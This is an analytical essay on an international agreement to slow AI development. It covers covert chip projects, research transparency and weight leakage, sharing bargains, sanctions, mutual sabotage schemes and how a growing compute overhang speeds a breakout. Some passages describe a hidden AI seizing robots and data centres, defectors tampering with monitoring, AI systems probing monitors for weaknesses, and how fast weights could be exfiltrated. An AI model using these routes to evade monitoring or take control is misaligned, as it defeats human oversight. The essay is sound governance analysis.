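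Some of Plan A's readers would rather limit the number of chips and leave algorithms alone, since chips are easier to control. *Additional research for Plan A* answers that the danger of covert projects favours the opposite approach, because algorithms spread to them and chips don't. Suppose the world had 20 million H100e instead of 200 million and still used half of them for research. A hidden project with 500,000 would then have a twentieth of the lawful research total instead of a two-hundredth, though a cheat would probably find it harder to collect that many. However, having more lawful chips also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous.

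### Why the starting date matters

A covert project begins with whatever AI its government has when the agreement starts. *Additional research for Plan A* says hidden projects become much more worrying if the agreement starts after companies have built an "automated coder", an AI that can take over a project's programming. A government could copy such a system onto its hidden chips before the inspectors arrived, and then it would need few human programmers. In the scenario, the agreement starts about a year before companies build an automated coder. The author thinks this timing looks very good and that an earlier start would be even better.

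Starting the agreement early also leaves a hidden project with more to discover. Suppose the leading labs, using all their chips, are one year of sixfold algorithmic progress away from a dangerous system. A project with a thirtieth of their chips then needs algorithms 180 times as efficient (30 × 6). If the agreement slows progress to twofold a year and everything leaks to the hidden project, this takes about 7.5 years. If the labs are two years away, the project needs a 1,080-fold improvement, which takes about 10.1 years. Starting the agreement a year earlier therefore adds about 2.6 years to the time the hidden project needs.

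*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* warns that a slowdown can also come too early. Researchers might spend it studying kinds of AI that nobody uses later, and the governments might lose patience before the dangerous period begins. Both objections apply more to stopping AI development early than to counting chips early. Two governments could start tracking chips and delay limits on research until they needed them.

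### Publishing the research

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes what the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency, in which companies would do their AI research in special data centres that record everything. A sealed database that no human could look inside would hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and some of the training data. A second database would hold the code, the prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning, and anyone could request material from it. Members of the public could also buy computing time in these data centres to run their own experiments on frontier models.

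Data could leave at only about one megabyte a second. Users would bid for this capacity, and everything sent out would also be published on the internet. The limit is meant to protect the weights, because a covert project that stole them could skip years of work. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that stealing them over the network would take decades. But a trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, which a thief using all the capacity could send out in 23 days. The theft would take decades only if the model were much larger or the thief got less than one per cent of the capacity. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from competition for capacity and from the public copy, in which somebody might recognise the stolen weights.

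A covert team could also learn from lawful AI by using it. The most dangerous uses would leave records, but the plan lets customers use models that are behind the frontier for ordinary work without leaving any. Those models would still refuse some requests, but they would probably be better than anything the covert team had, at least in the early years.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* also considers two arrangements that allow more secrecy. Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded area with auditors from both countries, but could go home. The only material to leave the area would be approved reports and weights bound for customers' data centres. Under algorithmic security, the researchers would have to stay inside and could not send messages out. The table combines the plan's estimates for algorithms with those in *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* for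 weights and overall progress.

| Arrangement | Algorithms leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The last column assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from the computing power used in training. A cheat can get the benefit of that computing power only by stealing weights. The authors call the estimates for algorithms very rough and say they are not security experts.

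If the figures are about right, ordinary secrecy achieves little. Almost half of the algorithms would leak even from a guarded site, because researchers remember what they have learned. At sixfold progress a year, a hidden project would take 2.8 years to overcome a 30-fold shortage of chips with full publication, and four years with filtered transparency. It would take about 13.6 years if the lawful researchers were locked in, but many good scientists seem unlikely to accept that for a decade.

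The main argument for publishing research is that governments would have to decide which kinds of AI are safe enough to allow, and would decide badly if their only well-informed advisers worked for the companies they were regulating. This argument is unrelated to covert projects. *Total Research Transparency Would Be Nice*, by a staff member of the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes the constraints outside evaluators now face. METR had to plan its argument about a company's risks before it could ask for information, and company lawyers then reviewed the answers. With open research, evaluators could look at everything before deciding what mattered. The author adds that governments would have to force companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the US would lose much of its lead over China.

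Publication also makes secret leads harder to keep. If rivals can see a company's new design at once, the company has less reason to pay for developing one, and less reason to fear that somebody else is about to do so. Cheating inside declared data centres is also harder, because a cheat can't predict what thousands of outsiders will check.

Critics doubt that publication would slow research much. One noted that Google's researchers freely published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that giving discoveries away has driven most technical progress for 200 years. Another thought that being first would still be worthwhile, even if rivals soon caught up. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* expects many researchers to keep looking for better algorithms simply because they enjoy it. It also warns that companies would have less reason to pay for safety research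 that their competitors could use for free, and proposes large subsidies.

Publication is also irreversible. If a paper turned out to contain a dangerous method, every covert project would already have it, and so would anyone who could apply it to a model with public weights. A delay before publication would leave some time to notice the danger. It would also hold a covert project back by about the length of the delay, but it would keep outside critics behind by the same amount.

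The group behind Plan A accepts these risks because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, written by one member of the group, puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the lawful ones, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at around 20 per cent over the first ten years. This is twice the group's estimate of the chance that a project reaches TED-AI undetected before 2040, partly because it also counts projects that the other side discovers but can't safely ignore. Accepting the risks makes sense if the governments succeed in slowing algorithmic progress, since there is then little to leak. If they fail, publication would give a covert project most of what it lacks.

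### Sharing discoveries so that a laggard does not race

The leaks discussed so far have only helped the cheat, but a leading country might also share its research on purpose, to reward others for not racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses a mathematical model to find out when this would work. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though the treaty is just one of the reasons.

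In the model, one state is ahead of another. In each period, a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Every discovery brings some immediate benefit. Each new discovery at the frontier also has a small chance of being "transformative AI", which ends the race with a lasting gain for the winner and a lasting loss for the other state.

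Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard an older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first and no longer has to worry about the laggard's accidents.

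Paying the laggard instead of sharing knowledge with it would not work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at the start, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

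Whether the bargain holds depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 per cent of periods, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10 per cent chance of being the transformative one. A leader working alone would therefore need 25 periods on average to reach it. If the laggard is two discoveries behind, both sides keep the bargain. If it is only one behind, the laggard prefers to race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries to itself, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

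This pattern appears when the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race with or without a deal. If they are worth too much, no deal is possible, however large the gap.

*The IAEA Solution* also finds that such bargains can survive without perfect monitoring by either side. A leader that hides a discovery usually has to give up the profit from using it. A laggard that cheats on a small scale poses little danger, and large-scale cheating requires hiring and purchases that the leader would probably notice. A little undetected cheating may even help, because it makes the bargain more attractive to a laggard that would otherwise refuse. But this reasoning holds only if small projects are harmless, and better algorithms could make them dangerous.

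Unlike this bargain, Plan A shares everything at once, so the gap shrinks towards zero. In the example, a laggard that is nearly level would rather race, so Plan A has to rely on inspectors and the common ceiling, rather than the gap, to deter it. Plan A also differs from the bargain in not promising the leader that it will reach the most powerful AI first. That probably makes it easier for China to accept, since two commentators discussed in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* think that China would not agree to stay behind permanently.

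Narrowing the gap could also do harm if the agreement later failed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model races in which states trade safety for speed. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. A race to superintelligence might well be like this, and two countries that had shared all their research would start it almost level.

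### A halt has nobody ahead of the cheat

A covert project with half a million H100s would reach the halt agreement's training limit in about 83 minutes, and no lawful project would then be ahead of it. It would get few new algorithms from lawful laboratories, though. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute guesses that if the 500 best researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at perhaps a third of the current rate. A covert team would probably make slower progress still, because it would have to make most of its discoveries itself.

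One Plan A author imagines a covert project with 100,000 chips that improves its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 between 2030 and 2040, or about 1.3 to 1.6 times a year. By 2040, the project is a few years from fully automating AI research, while governments are still arguing about how to restart lawful development. The author thinks such a project would gain little advantage under Plan A but might gain a lot under a halt, and doesn't find it obvious which agreement would cope better overall.

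Another participant was less worried, arguing that although a halt makes it easier for a cheat to get ahead, it also makes the lead harder to use. If the world had dismantled its advanced chip factories, a clever hidden AI would still need robots, weapons and more chips, and other countries would probably notice somebody building them. Under Plan A, the robots and data centres would already exist, and a hidden AI that was smarter than all the others might find a way to take control of some of them.

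Under Plan A, lawful research gives the governments some idea of what a given number of chips can do. Twenty years into a halt, they would also have no good way to tell how far a cheat might have got. The researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore discusses a "shadow" project, in which international authorities would develop AI under close supervision, using only as many chips as they expect a covert project to have. Its progress would show roughly what a cheat could have achieved.

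The researcher has mixed feelings about using a lawful shadow project to stay ahead of a hidden one. Such a project resembles a company hiring hackers to test its own security, but it could also mean, in the researcher's words, that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff". If international supervision could make this kind of development safe, there would be little need for a halt.

If a shadow project built something dangerous with 100,000 chips, the governments would also know that a cheat could do the same, but if it failed, a cheat with a better idea might still succeed. The project's staff would learn the very algorithms that the agreement is meant to prevent, and the AI Futures Project estimates that almost half of these would leak if the staff could go home. A more limited version might stop at a fixed level of ability and measure only how few chips are needed to reach it.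 The authorities could then lower the limit on training before it became useless, without building anything more capable than existing systems. The researcher leaves such details to whoever negotiates the agreement.

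## What would happen after cheating was discovered?

In January 1961 Fred Charles Iklé, a strategist at RAND, published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection – What?". American scientists were working on ways to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought the government was neglecting what to do after detecting one. He argued that a state tempted to cheat worries about how the other side will react, and that better instruments won't stop a state that expects no reaction. He also thought democracies would find it hard to react, because the evidence is usually open to argument and a leader who recommended the agreement has to admit that it has failed.

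Britain's response to German rearmament had already set a bad precedent. In March 1935 Germany announced that it had an air force and was bringing back conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles prohibited. Britain protested, but three months later it signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a fleet 35 per cent the size of Britain's, far above the treaty limit.

The Krasnoyarsk radar is a milder case. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help to guide missile defences. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge one under construction in central Siberia. Soviet officials said it was for tracking satellites. The United States complained for six years but stayed in the treaty and signed another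 arms treaty with Moscow during that time. It eventually refused to conclude a new agreement on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The slow response did little harm because the radar never operated, but a covert AI project could finish if it had six more years after being discovered.

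Governments can move faster if they are frightened enough. Israel bombed the Syrian reactor in September 2007, about six months after it obtained photographs from inside. But Syria was much weaker than Israel, and Israel said nothing publicly about the attack for years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. After Iran's Natanz plant was exposed in 2002, the UN Security Council took over four years to impose sanctions, and nobody bombed the plant until 2025.

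### What a doubtful response does to the odds

The earlier calculation assumed that discovery always ends a covert project and brings a penalty, P. If the other side might do nothing, the cheat gains twice, because it may escape the penalty and may also get to finish the project. Take the ten-year project with a detection rate of 0.2 a year, and suppose that finishing always brings victory. If a discovery that brings no response leaves the project running as before, the agreement deters the cheat only when victory is worth less than these amounts:

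| Chance that discovery brings a response | Limit on the value of victory |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.4P |
| 90% | 3.5P |
| 50% | 0.76P |
| 10% | 0.09P |

A 10% chance of no response nearly halves the limit, and a 50% chance of no response reduces it by a factor of more than eight. Doubling the number of inspectors can't make up for this, because even if they were certain to find the project, a 50% chance of a response would leave the limit at P.

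### Sanctions first, bombs last

The halt agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed procedure. A government that suspects a violation notifies the country concerned, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this step, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complainant can ask an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, for a challenge inspection. Once the council approves the inspection, the host country has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles that leave before then.

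Inspectors could arrive within about a week of a complaint, which is soon enough if the project is still years from completion. However, the council, which includes the accused country, must approve every inspection by consensus. If China blocked an inspection of a Chinese site, the United States could draw its own conclusions, but it would have to act without having seen inside the site.

If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. A member may also take such action on its own if it has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member should first try milder measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.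 The attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews the attack afterwards. All members promise in advance not to retaliate against a measured attack.

That last promise is hard to believe. A government that has broken the treaty to build a secret data centre probably won't feel bound by the treaty when somebody bombs the data centre. The Security Council wouldn't be much help, since the United States and China can both veto its decisions.

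Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for forcible action. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998, after Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, the bombing campaign Operation Desert Fox was meant to reduce Iraq's ability to make forbidden weapons. These precedents make it fairly believable that the coalition would attack a small country with an illegal data centre. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so the precedents are poor evidence that the United States would bomb a data centre in China, or that China would bomb one in the United States.

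The MIRI team thinks stating the threat openly would strengthen deterrence. But a written threat doesn't make leaders afraid of superintelligence, and a country considering cheating would judge the threat by what its rival's current leaders believe.

### Sabotage without an agreement

Some strategists think threats could restrain both countries without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country came close to a decisive advantage in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert attacks that spoil training runs and going as far as physical strikes on data centres. Because each country would expect this, none would try to gain such an advantage. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney presents the argument as starting from a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds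 superintelligence alone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered critics by repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) agrees that states would respond, but argues that their threats would probably fail to deter rivals. It applies a checklist of what deterrence requires, taken from research on the subject. The forbidden action must involve crossing a red line that is clear and possible to monitor. The rival must believe that the threatening state is able and willing to act. The rival must also care about costs and benefits, and the threatened harm must outweigh what it hopes to gain.

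The red line is the main difficulty. Hendrycks suggested drawing it at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a fleet to be noticeable and to take months to produce superintelligence. The MIRI essay points out that others expect superintelligence to come much faster, and that a state that waits until then to act has almost no margin for error. AI systems also take over only a little more of the research each year, so no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack. Developers themselves can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service knows less than they do.

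Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept them. As the MIRI essay observes, this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack over something it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it.

Sabotage may also achieve too little. A developer whose training run has been corrupted can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated cyberattacks, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different owners and equipment, and somebody who notices an attack can turn off the power before it spreads. In exercises, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotage each other's projects, and both sides carry on more slowly. The MIRI essay reports that its author had yet to see an exercise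 in which sabotage, or even military strikes, stopped AI development. These exercises are weak evidence, since there have been few of them and somebody has to decide what each attack would do, but they fit what happened with Stuxnet.

If sabotage only causes delay, a state would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Deterrence by denial then becomes deterrence by punishment, which carries a greater risk of war. The essay instead proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor.

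An agreement can provide such a line. Inspectors can count undeclared chips, and they are in the country before anyone makes a threat. Delaying a covert project under Plan A is also worth more than delaying a leading laboratory, because lawful projects keep advancing in the meantime.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls the plan's enforcement system "a version of MAIM", but here the US and Chinese governments deliberately make themselves easy to sabotage. Under mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), the United States builds nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China can destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada, where the United States can. Each country's chips also stop working unless they regularly receive encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the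 ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says the foreign locations should allow either side to destroy the other's machines without bloodshed or starting a world war.

MACD is better suited to open breakout than to covert projects. In a breakout, the declared chips do the forbidden work, so destroying them stops it. A hidden cluster would presumably use chips that aren't controlled by outside messages. If inspectors learned that one existed, the other side could punish the cheating side by destroying its lawful data centres, but the hidden chips would keep running until somebody found and disabled them.

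Tom Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A, but in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* he doubts that the threat would work even against a breakout, because a government would have to notice the breach and be willing and able to destroy the computing power in time.

The other side would have to notice the cheating quickly. Because the world would have far more computing power by then, AI progress after a breakdown could be so fast that a delay of several days would be fatal. A clever defector would first tamper with the monitoring equipment, then start the forbidden research in secret and keep copying the results out of the data centres. After the other side destroyed the machines, the defector would still have the model weights and the new algorithms, and a head start in rebuilding. It could also use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring.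 Davidson proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse this kind of work, but admits that this would be tricky, because the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

The defector would also prepare to resist. It might have secretly disabled the mechanism that makes its chips depend on the other side's messages, and it could fly in troops to defend its data centres. To keep troops away, Davidson would prohibit the United States from having any military presence near its own data centres or the country that hosts them, and would apply the same rule to other countries. Enforcement becomes harder still once a third power can run a dangerous project.

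Governments could reduce both problems with better equipment and well-chosen sites. Davidson worries most about the remaining problem, which is whether a government would be willing to act. Money and engineering help much less with that.

### Why the victim might not use the weapon

Suppose China discovers that the United States is using its declared data centres to race to superintelligence in violation of the agreement. China can destroy those data centres, but the United States would then destroy China's. Or China can start racing too, in which case both countries keep their data centres.

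The US does not launch a nuclear attack on Russia because it knows that Russia would strike back. If the US cheated on the agreement, the same reasoning would make China hesitate to destroy American data centres, because it knows the US would destroy China's in return. Fear of retaliation prevents nuclear attacks, but under MACD it protects the cheat, because the agreement relies on the victim to strike. The victim of a breakout also has more to lose by striking, since it would be choosing to sacrifice a working economy, whereas a country that has suffered a nuclear attack has little left to protect.

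The threat could easily fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China counts the destruction of its own data centres as a loss of 10, and the disaster it fears, whether American domination or an AI that nobody controls, as a loss of 50. If destroying the American machines cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 30 per cent, China avoids an expected loss of 15 and should act. But if its analysts are only 60 per cent sure that the United States is cheating, the expected benefit falls to 9, which is less than 10, and China should hold back. It should also hold back if its leaders argue for three days and half the benefit of 15 is gone by then, leaving 7.5.

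The losses from responding would grow every year. Destroying data centres isn't enough if the defector can quickly build new ones, so the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild those factories. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots in special zones that the other side can reach. By the late 2030s, they might make up most of the physical economy. If China's own loss rose from 10 to 30 in the example above, China should not act even with perfect evidence and no delay. Davidson notes that Nvidia has lobbied successfully against American export controls on its chips, and expects far greater pressure against destroying most of the economy.

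Mutual destruction would also leave China in a weaker position to race. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each country also keeps as much computing power as it had before the agreement in "cold storage", which MACD doesn't threaten. The United States has ten times as much in storage as China, so after mutual destruction China would fall from more than half of the United States' computing power to a tenth. On these figures, an American threat to use MACD is more believable than a Chinese one, so MACD would do more to deter China than to deter the United States.

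Davidson concludes that MACD depends on both governments staying convinced that a fast intelligence explosion would carry an unacceptable risk of AI takeover. Presidents change, and public support for the slowdown may fade. His comparison may somewhat overstate what the victim gives up. If a successful breakout would put the victim's whole economy at the winner's mercy, the data centres it saves by holding back may not be worth much. A government that saw defeat as nearly certain might therefore destroy everything. But it would have to conclude this within days, on disputed evidence, while every large company in the country urged it to wait.

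### Taking the decision away from people

Davidson's possible fix is that, as computing power accumulates, the two governments could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval whenever they detect a violation. A potential defector could then no longer hope that the other side's leaders would lose their nerve or deliberate for a few days.

An automatic system would also act on its mistakes. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the sensors. A machine programmed to launch in response to that signal would have started a nuclear war. Destroying data centres in Mongolia would be far less terrible, but doing so because of a faulty sensor could still wreck two economies.

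The machine would also need an exact definition of a violation. People can define some breaches exactly, such as a data centre that stops sending monitoring data, but a forbidden advance in algorithms is much harder to define. A defector who knew the definition would try to stay just outside it. Hackers, or an AI trying to cripple human governments or rival AI systems, might also trigger the system deliberately. Giving an AI sole control over most of their industry would also be a strange choice for two countries that were slowing AI down because they didn't trust it.

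Each country would need to persuade the other that its leaders had no secret way to switch off its automatic bombing system, though most leaders would want one. Such a system would also break the agreement to keep humans involved that Bessent said Trump and Xi had reached in Shenzhen.

The "continue" messages would allow a less drastic kind of automation. The chips could stop whenever the monitoring equipment stopped transmitting, and start again once officials from both countries were satisfied. A false alarm would then interrupt computing for a few hours or days, so the two governments could respond automatically to weaker evidence. This wouldn't stop a defector who had disabled the lock on the chips, but in the much more common case of a doubtful alarm, a frightened leader would not need to order an attack.

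### Disputes that nobody should settle by bombing

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the July 2026 critique of Plan A's reliance on bargaining between leaders, points out that the plan explains how the two countries could destroy each other's computing power but gives no procedure for settling an ordinary disagreement. Plan A's scenario includes such a disagreement. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators think it is dangerous, partly because safety tests done before release would no longer show what the AI might learn later. The American president calls Xi. They bargain, threaten and shout, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

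The critic gives the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures as an example of what is missing. Before either government puts its data centres within the other's reach, it will want to know how such disputes would be settled. The critic suspects that the two countries would struggle to agree on a procedure, because each would reject one that favoured the other and neither would want to give third countries the deciding vote.

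One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best, but welcomed better proposals and might work on the question later. Even without a better structure, the author argued, open research and MACD would be a big improvement on the present, when countries also have to improvise but have less information and no agreed means of stopping each other.

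The critic answered that a senior official in Beijing or Washington would be trading a vague danger from AI for a definite one from a rival. MACD could also be used for purposes unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by having both sides' chips destroyed. Chinese leaders might in turn worry about an unstable American president, and the imbalance in cold storage gives them another reason to worry.

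The critic also pointed out that a missile launch is much easier to recognise than a dangerous advance in AI. Radar can detect missiles, and each side knows that the other has it. The equivalent for AI might be a panel of experts known for disagreeing. An official who doubts that the experts would ever agree will expect MACD to fail when needed, and may expect somebody to use it for some other reason.

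This criticism is more convincing about disputed research than about hidden data centres. Half a million undeclared chips under a dam violate the agreement by any reading, and inspectors can photograph them. Whether a new training method is too dangerous to allow is a matter of judgement, and destroying two countries' data centres over a wrong judgement would be absurd. The halt agreement's deadlines for explanations and inspections could be added to Plan A fairly easily. They wouldn't break a deadlock between two governments with vetoes, but each government would at least know what had to happen before anyone used the weapons.

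### Why a smaller threat can deter more

A potential cheat cares about the harm it expects. Suppose full destruction would do it 100 units of harm, but it sees only a 2 per cent chance that its rival would go that far, so the expected harm is 2 units. If it sees an 80 per cent chance of a smaller response that would do 10 units of harm, the expected harm is 8 units, and the smaller threat deters four times as much.

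The victim is more likely to carry out a smaller threat because it risks less by doing so. It can also act on weaker evidence, since a mistake is easier to undo. And a smaller response is less likely to destroy an agreement the victim wants to keep. If a government agrees with *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* that a breakdown of the agreement is a bigger risk than covert projects, it may prefer to ignore a modest violation when the only alternative is MACD.

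For example, if inspectors found strong evidence of a hidden cluster and the host refused to open the site, the other side could withhold "continue" messages from 5 per cent of the host's lawful chips in the first week and double that share each week. By the fifth week, 80 per cent would have stopped. The host could end this at any time by letting the inspectors in, and nobody would have destroyed anything. The host would probably retaliate by switching off the same share of its accuser's chips, but in the first week the accuser would risk only 5 per cent of its computing power, a loss its leaders could defend at home.

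MIRI's essay on MAIM describes a similar advantage in an escalation ladder. A state whose threats others doubt can show its resolve one step at a time, and the other side has a chance to back down after each. The steps are more believable if both governments have agreed on them beforehand, because leaders then don't have to invent a punishment during a crisis. The halt agreement's requirement that the attacker state when it will stop also helps, because a cheat that expects the punishment to continue whatever it does has no reason to give in.

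Rewarding the victim for enforcing the rules would also help. The halt agreement allows the council to make a violator give up AI hardware. If those chips went to the monitored data centres of the country that exposed the violation, that country would have a reason to press its case. Letting the victim resume forbidden development would be a stronger incentive, but it would restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

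A government that expects to win everything may put up with small penalties. The penalties must therefore escalate to closing the hidden site, and the cheat must believe that its rival would go that far. The gradual shutdown would also give the cheat five weeks to move its chips or copy its results elsewhere, so inspectors would need to watch the site closely from the first day.

If a covert project still needs four years when inspectors find it, five weeks of mounting pressure would use up little of that time. In an open breakout, the defector might need only days, so the victim would have to decide almost at once whether to destroy everything.

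## Does the computing power that keeps lawful projects ahead make a breakdown more dangerous?

Plan A lets lawful companies keep adding chips for a decade while governments hold back better algorithms. Those chips keep lawful projects ahead of a hidden one, but a government that openly breaks the agreement can use them to develop AI much faster than anyone could have before the agreement began. The victim of such a breakout might have only days to respond. AI researchers call this unused potential an overhang, and Davidson, writing for Forethought, calls it "dry tinder". He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then uses flammable wood to build huge structures for studying it.

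### From more chips to a faster explosion

Davidson starts from the AI Futures Project's own projections, in which the world's stock of AI chips grows about fivefold a year from 2030 and is roughly 125 times as large after three years. Growth continues at that pace for one more year and then slows to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year, so the stock grows about another 80-fold by 2040. Davidson rounds both figures to 100, which gives 10,000-fold growth overall.

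He also cites an AI Futures Project estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. With a hundredfold increase by 2033, an explosion would be about 25 times faster than in 2030 (5 × 5). With a 10,000-fold increase by 2040, it would be about 600 times faster (5^4 = 625). An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

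The multiplication is correct, but a small change in the estimate makes a big difference after four steps. Kokotajlo gave a lower figure in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He guessed that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. An explosion would then be 9 times faster in 2033 and 81 times faster in 2040, so it would take 41 days and then four and a half days, instead of a year.

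This lower figure is less reassuring than it looks because it also applies to hidden projects. If a tenfold shortage of chips slows research fivefold, a project with a thirtieth of a leading lab's chips needs about 11 years to do one year of the lab's work. If the shortage slows research only threefold, the project needs about five years. So any reason to doubt that extra chips would make a breakout so fast is also a reason to doubt that a lack of chips would hold back a covert project for a decade.

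Both estimates probably overstate the speed by 2040, because some steps take time however many chips there are. One reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that more computing power won't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. If such steps make up 30 days of the original year, then at Davidson's speeds the explosion would take 43 days in 2033 and 31 days in 2040. Most of the added danger would therefore arrive in the first three years.

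The projected number of chips is also very ambitious. If all the chips were H100s, a hundred times the scenario's starting stock of 200 million would draw about 28 terawatts, roughly eight times the electricity the world generates today. Even if chips became 20 times as efficient by 2033, they would need about 40 per cent of today's supply. The scenario can accommodate this because its economy is growing by around 85 per cent a year by then, according to Rodriguez and Cox. If the economy grows more slowly, the overhang will also grow more slowly.

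A state that broke out of the agreement would also struggle to use all its chips for training. Kokotajlo says builders could limit the connections between chips in the data centres that serve customers, which would make training there extremely inefficient. But those chips could still run copies of AI researchers, which an intelligence explosion needs in large numbers.

However, Davidson's calculation covers only chips. Under Plan A, companies may develop algorithms that the governments consider too dangerous to use, as long as they publish them. A defector could adopt all of these algorithms at once. It would also start with the expert-level AI that lawful companies have had since the mid-2030s, so it would have less research left to do.

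Plan A's starting date for the agreement may also be wrong. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Several of them also wrote Plan A, in which the agreement takes full effect in 2030. If their new forecast is right, an agreement on that timetable would come too late to prevent the first intelligence explosion. An agreement that began in time would start with fewer chips, so the same factories would multiply the stock faster.

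### Why each side might strike first

A faster explosion leaves less time to stop it. The table shows how much of the work a defector would finish before its rival responded, if the response took three days and the work went at an even pace.

| Year of breakout | Length if 10 times the chips means 5 times the speed | Finished after three days | Length if it means 3 times the speed | Finished after three days |
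|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 year | 1% | 1 year | 1% |
| 2033 | 15 days | 21% | 41 days | 7% |
| 2040 | 14 hours | All of it | 4.5 days | 67% |

The defector's chance of success therefore rises every year, even if neither government becomes more ambitious. The invented payoffs used earlier illustrate the effect on a government that would rather comply. Mutual compliance was worth 4 to each side, and mutual cheating was worth 2. Cheating alone was worth 5 if it succeeded and 1 if the other side stopped it. Complying alone was worth 0, or 1 if the complying side had enough warning to restart development.

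Suppose that early in the agreement each side has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a lone defector and would have enough warning. A government should then comply if it is at least 28 per cent confident that its rival will. Suppose that ten years later the chance of stopping a defector has dropped to 30 per cent and the warning comes too late to be useful. The government now needs to be at least 91 per cent confident to comply. A government that is 80 per cent confident that its rival will comply would have complied at the start, but should now break out.

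Its rival can do the same calculation, and each will realise that the other may attack out of fear. Schelling described this problem for nuclear weapons in the 1950s. If striking first brings a large advantage, two sides that both want peace can still reason their way into a war. An AI breakout might tempt governments more than a nuclear attack did, because they could begin a breakout without killing anybody.

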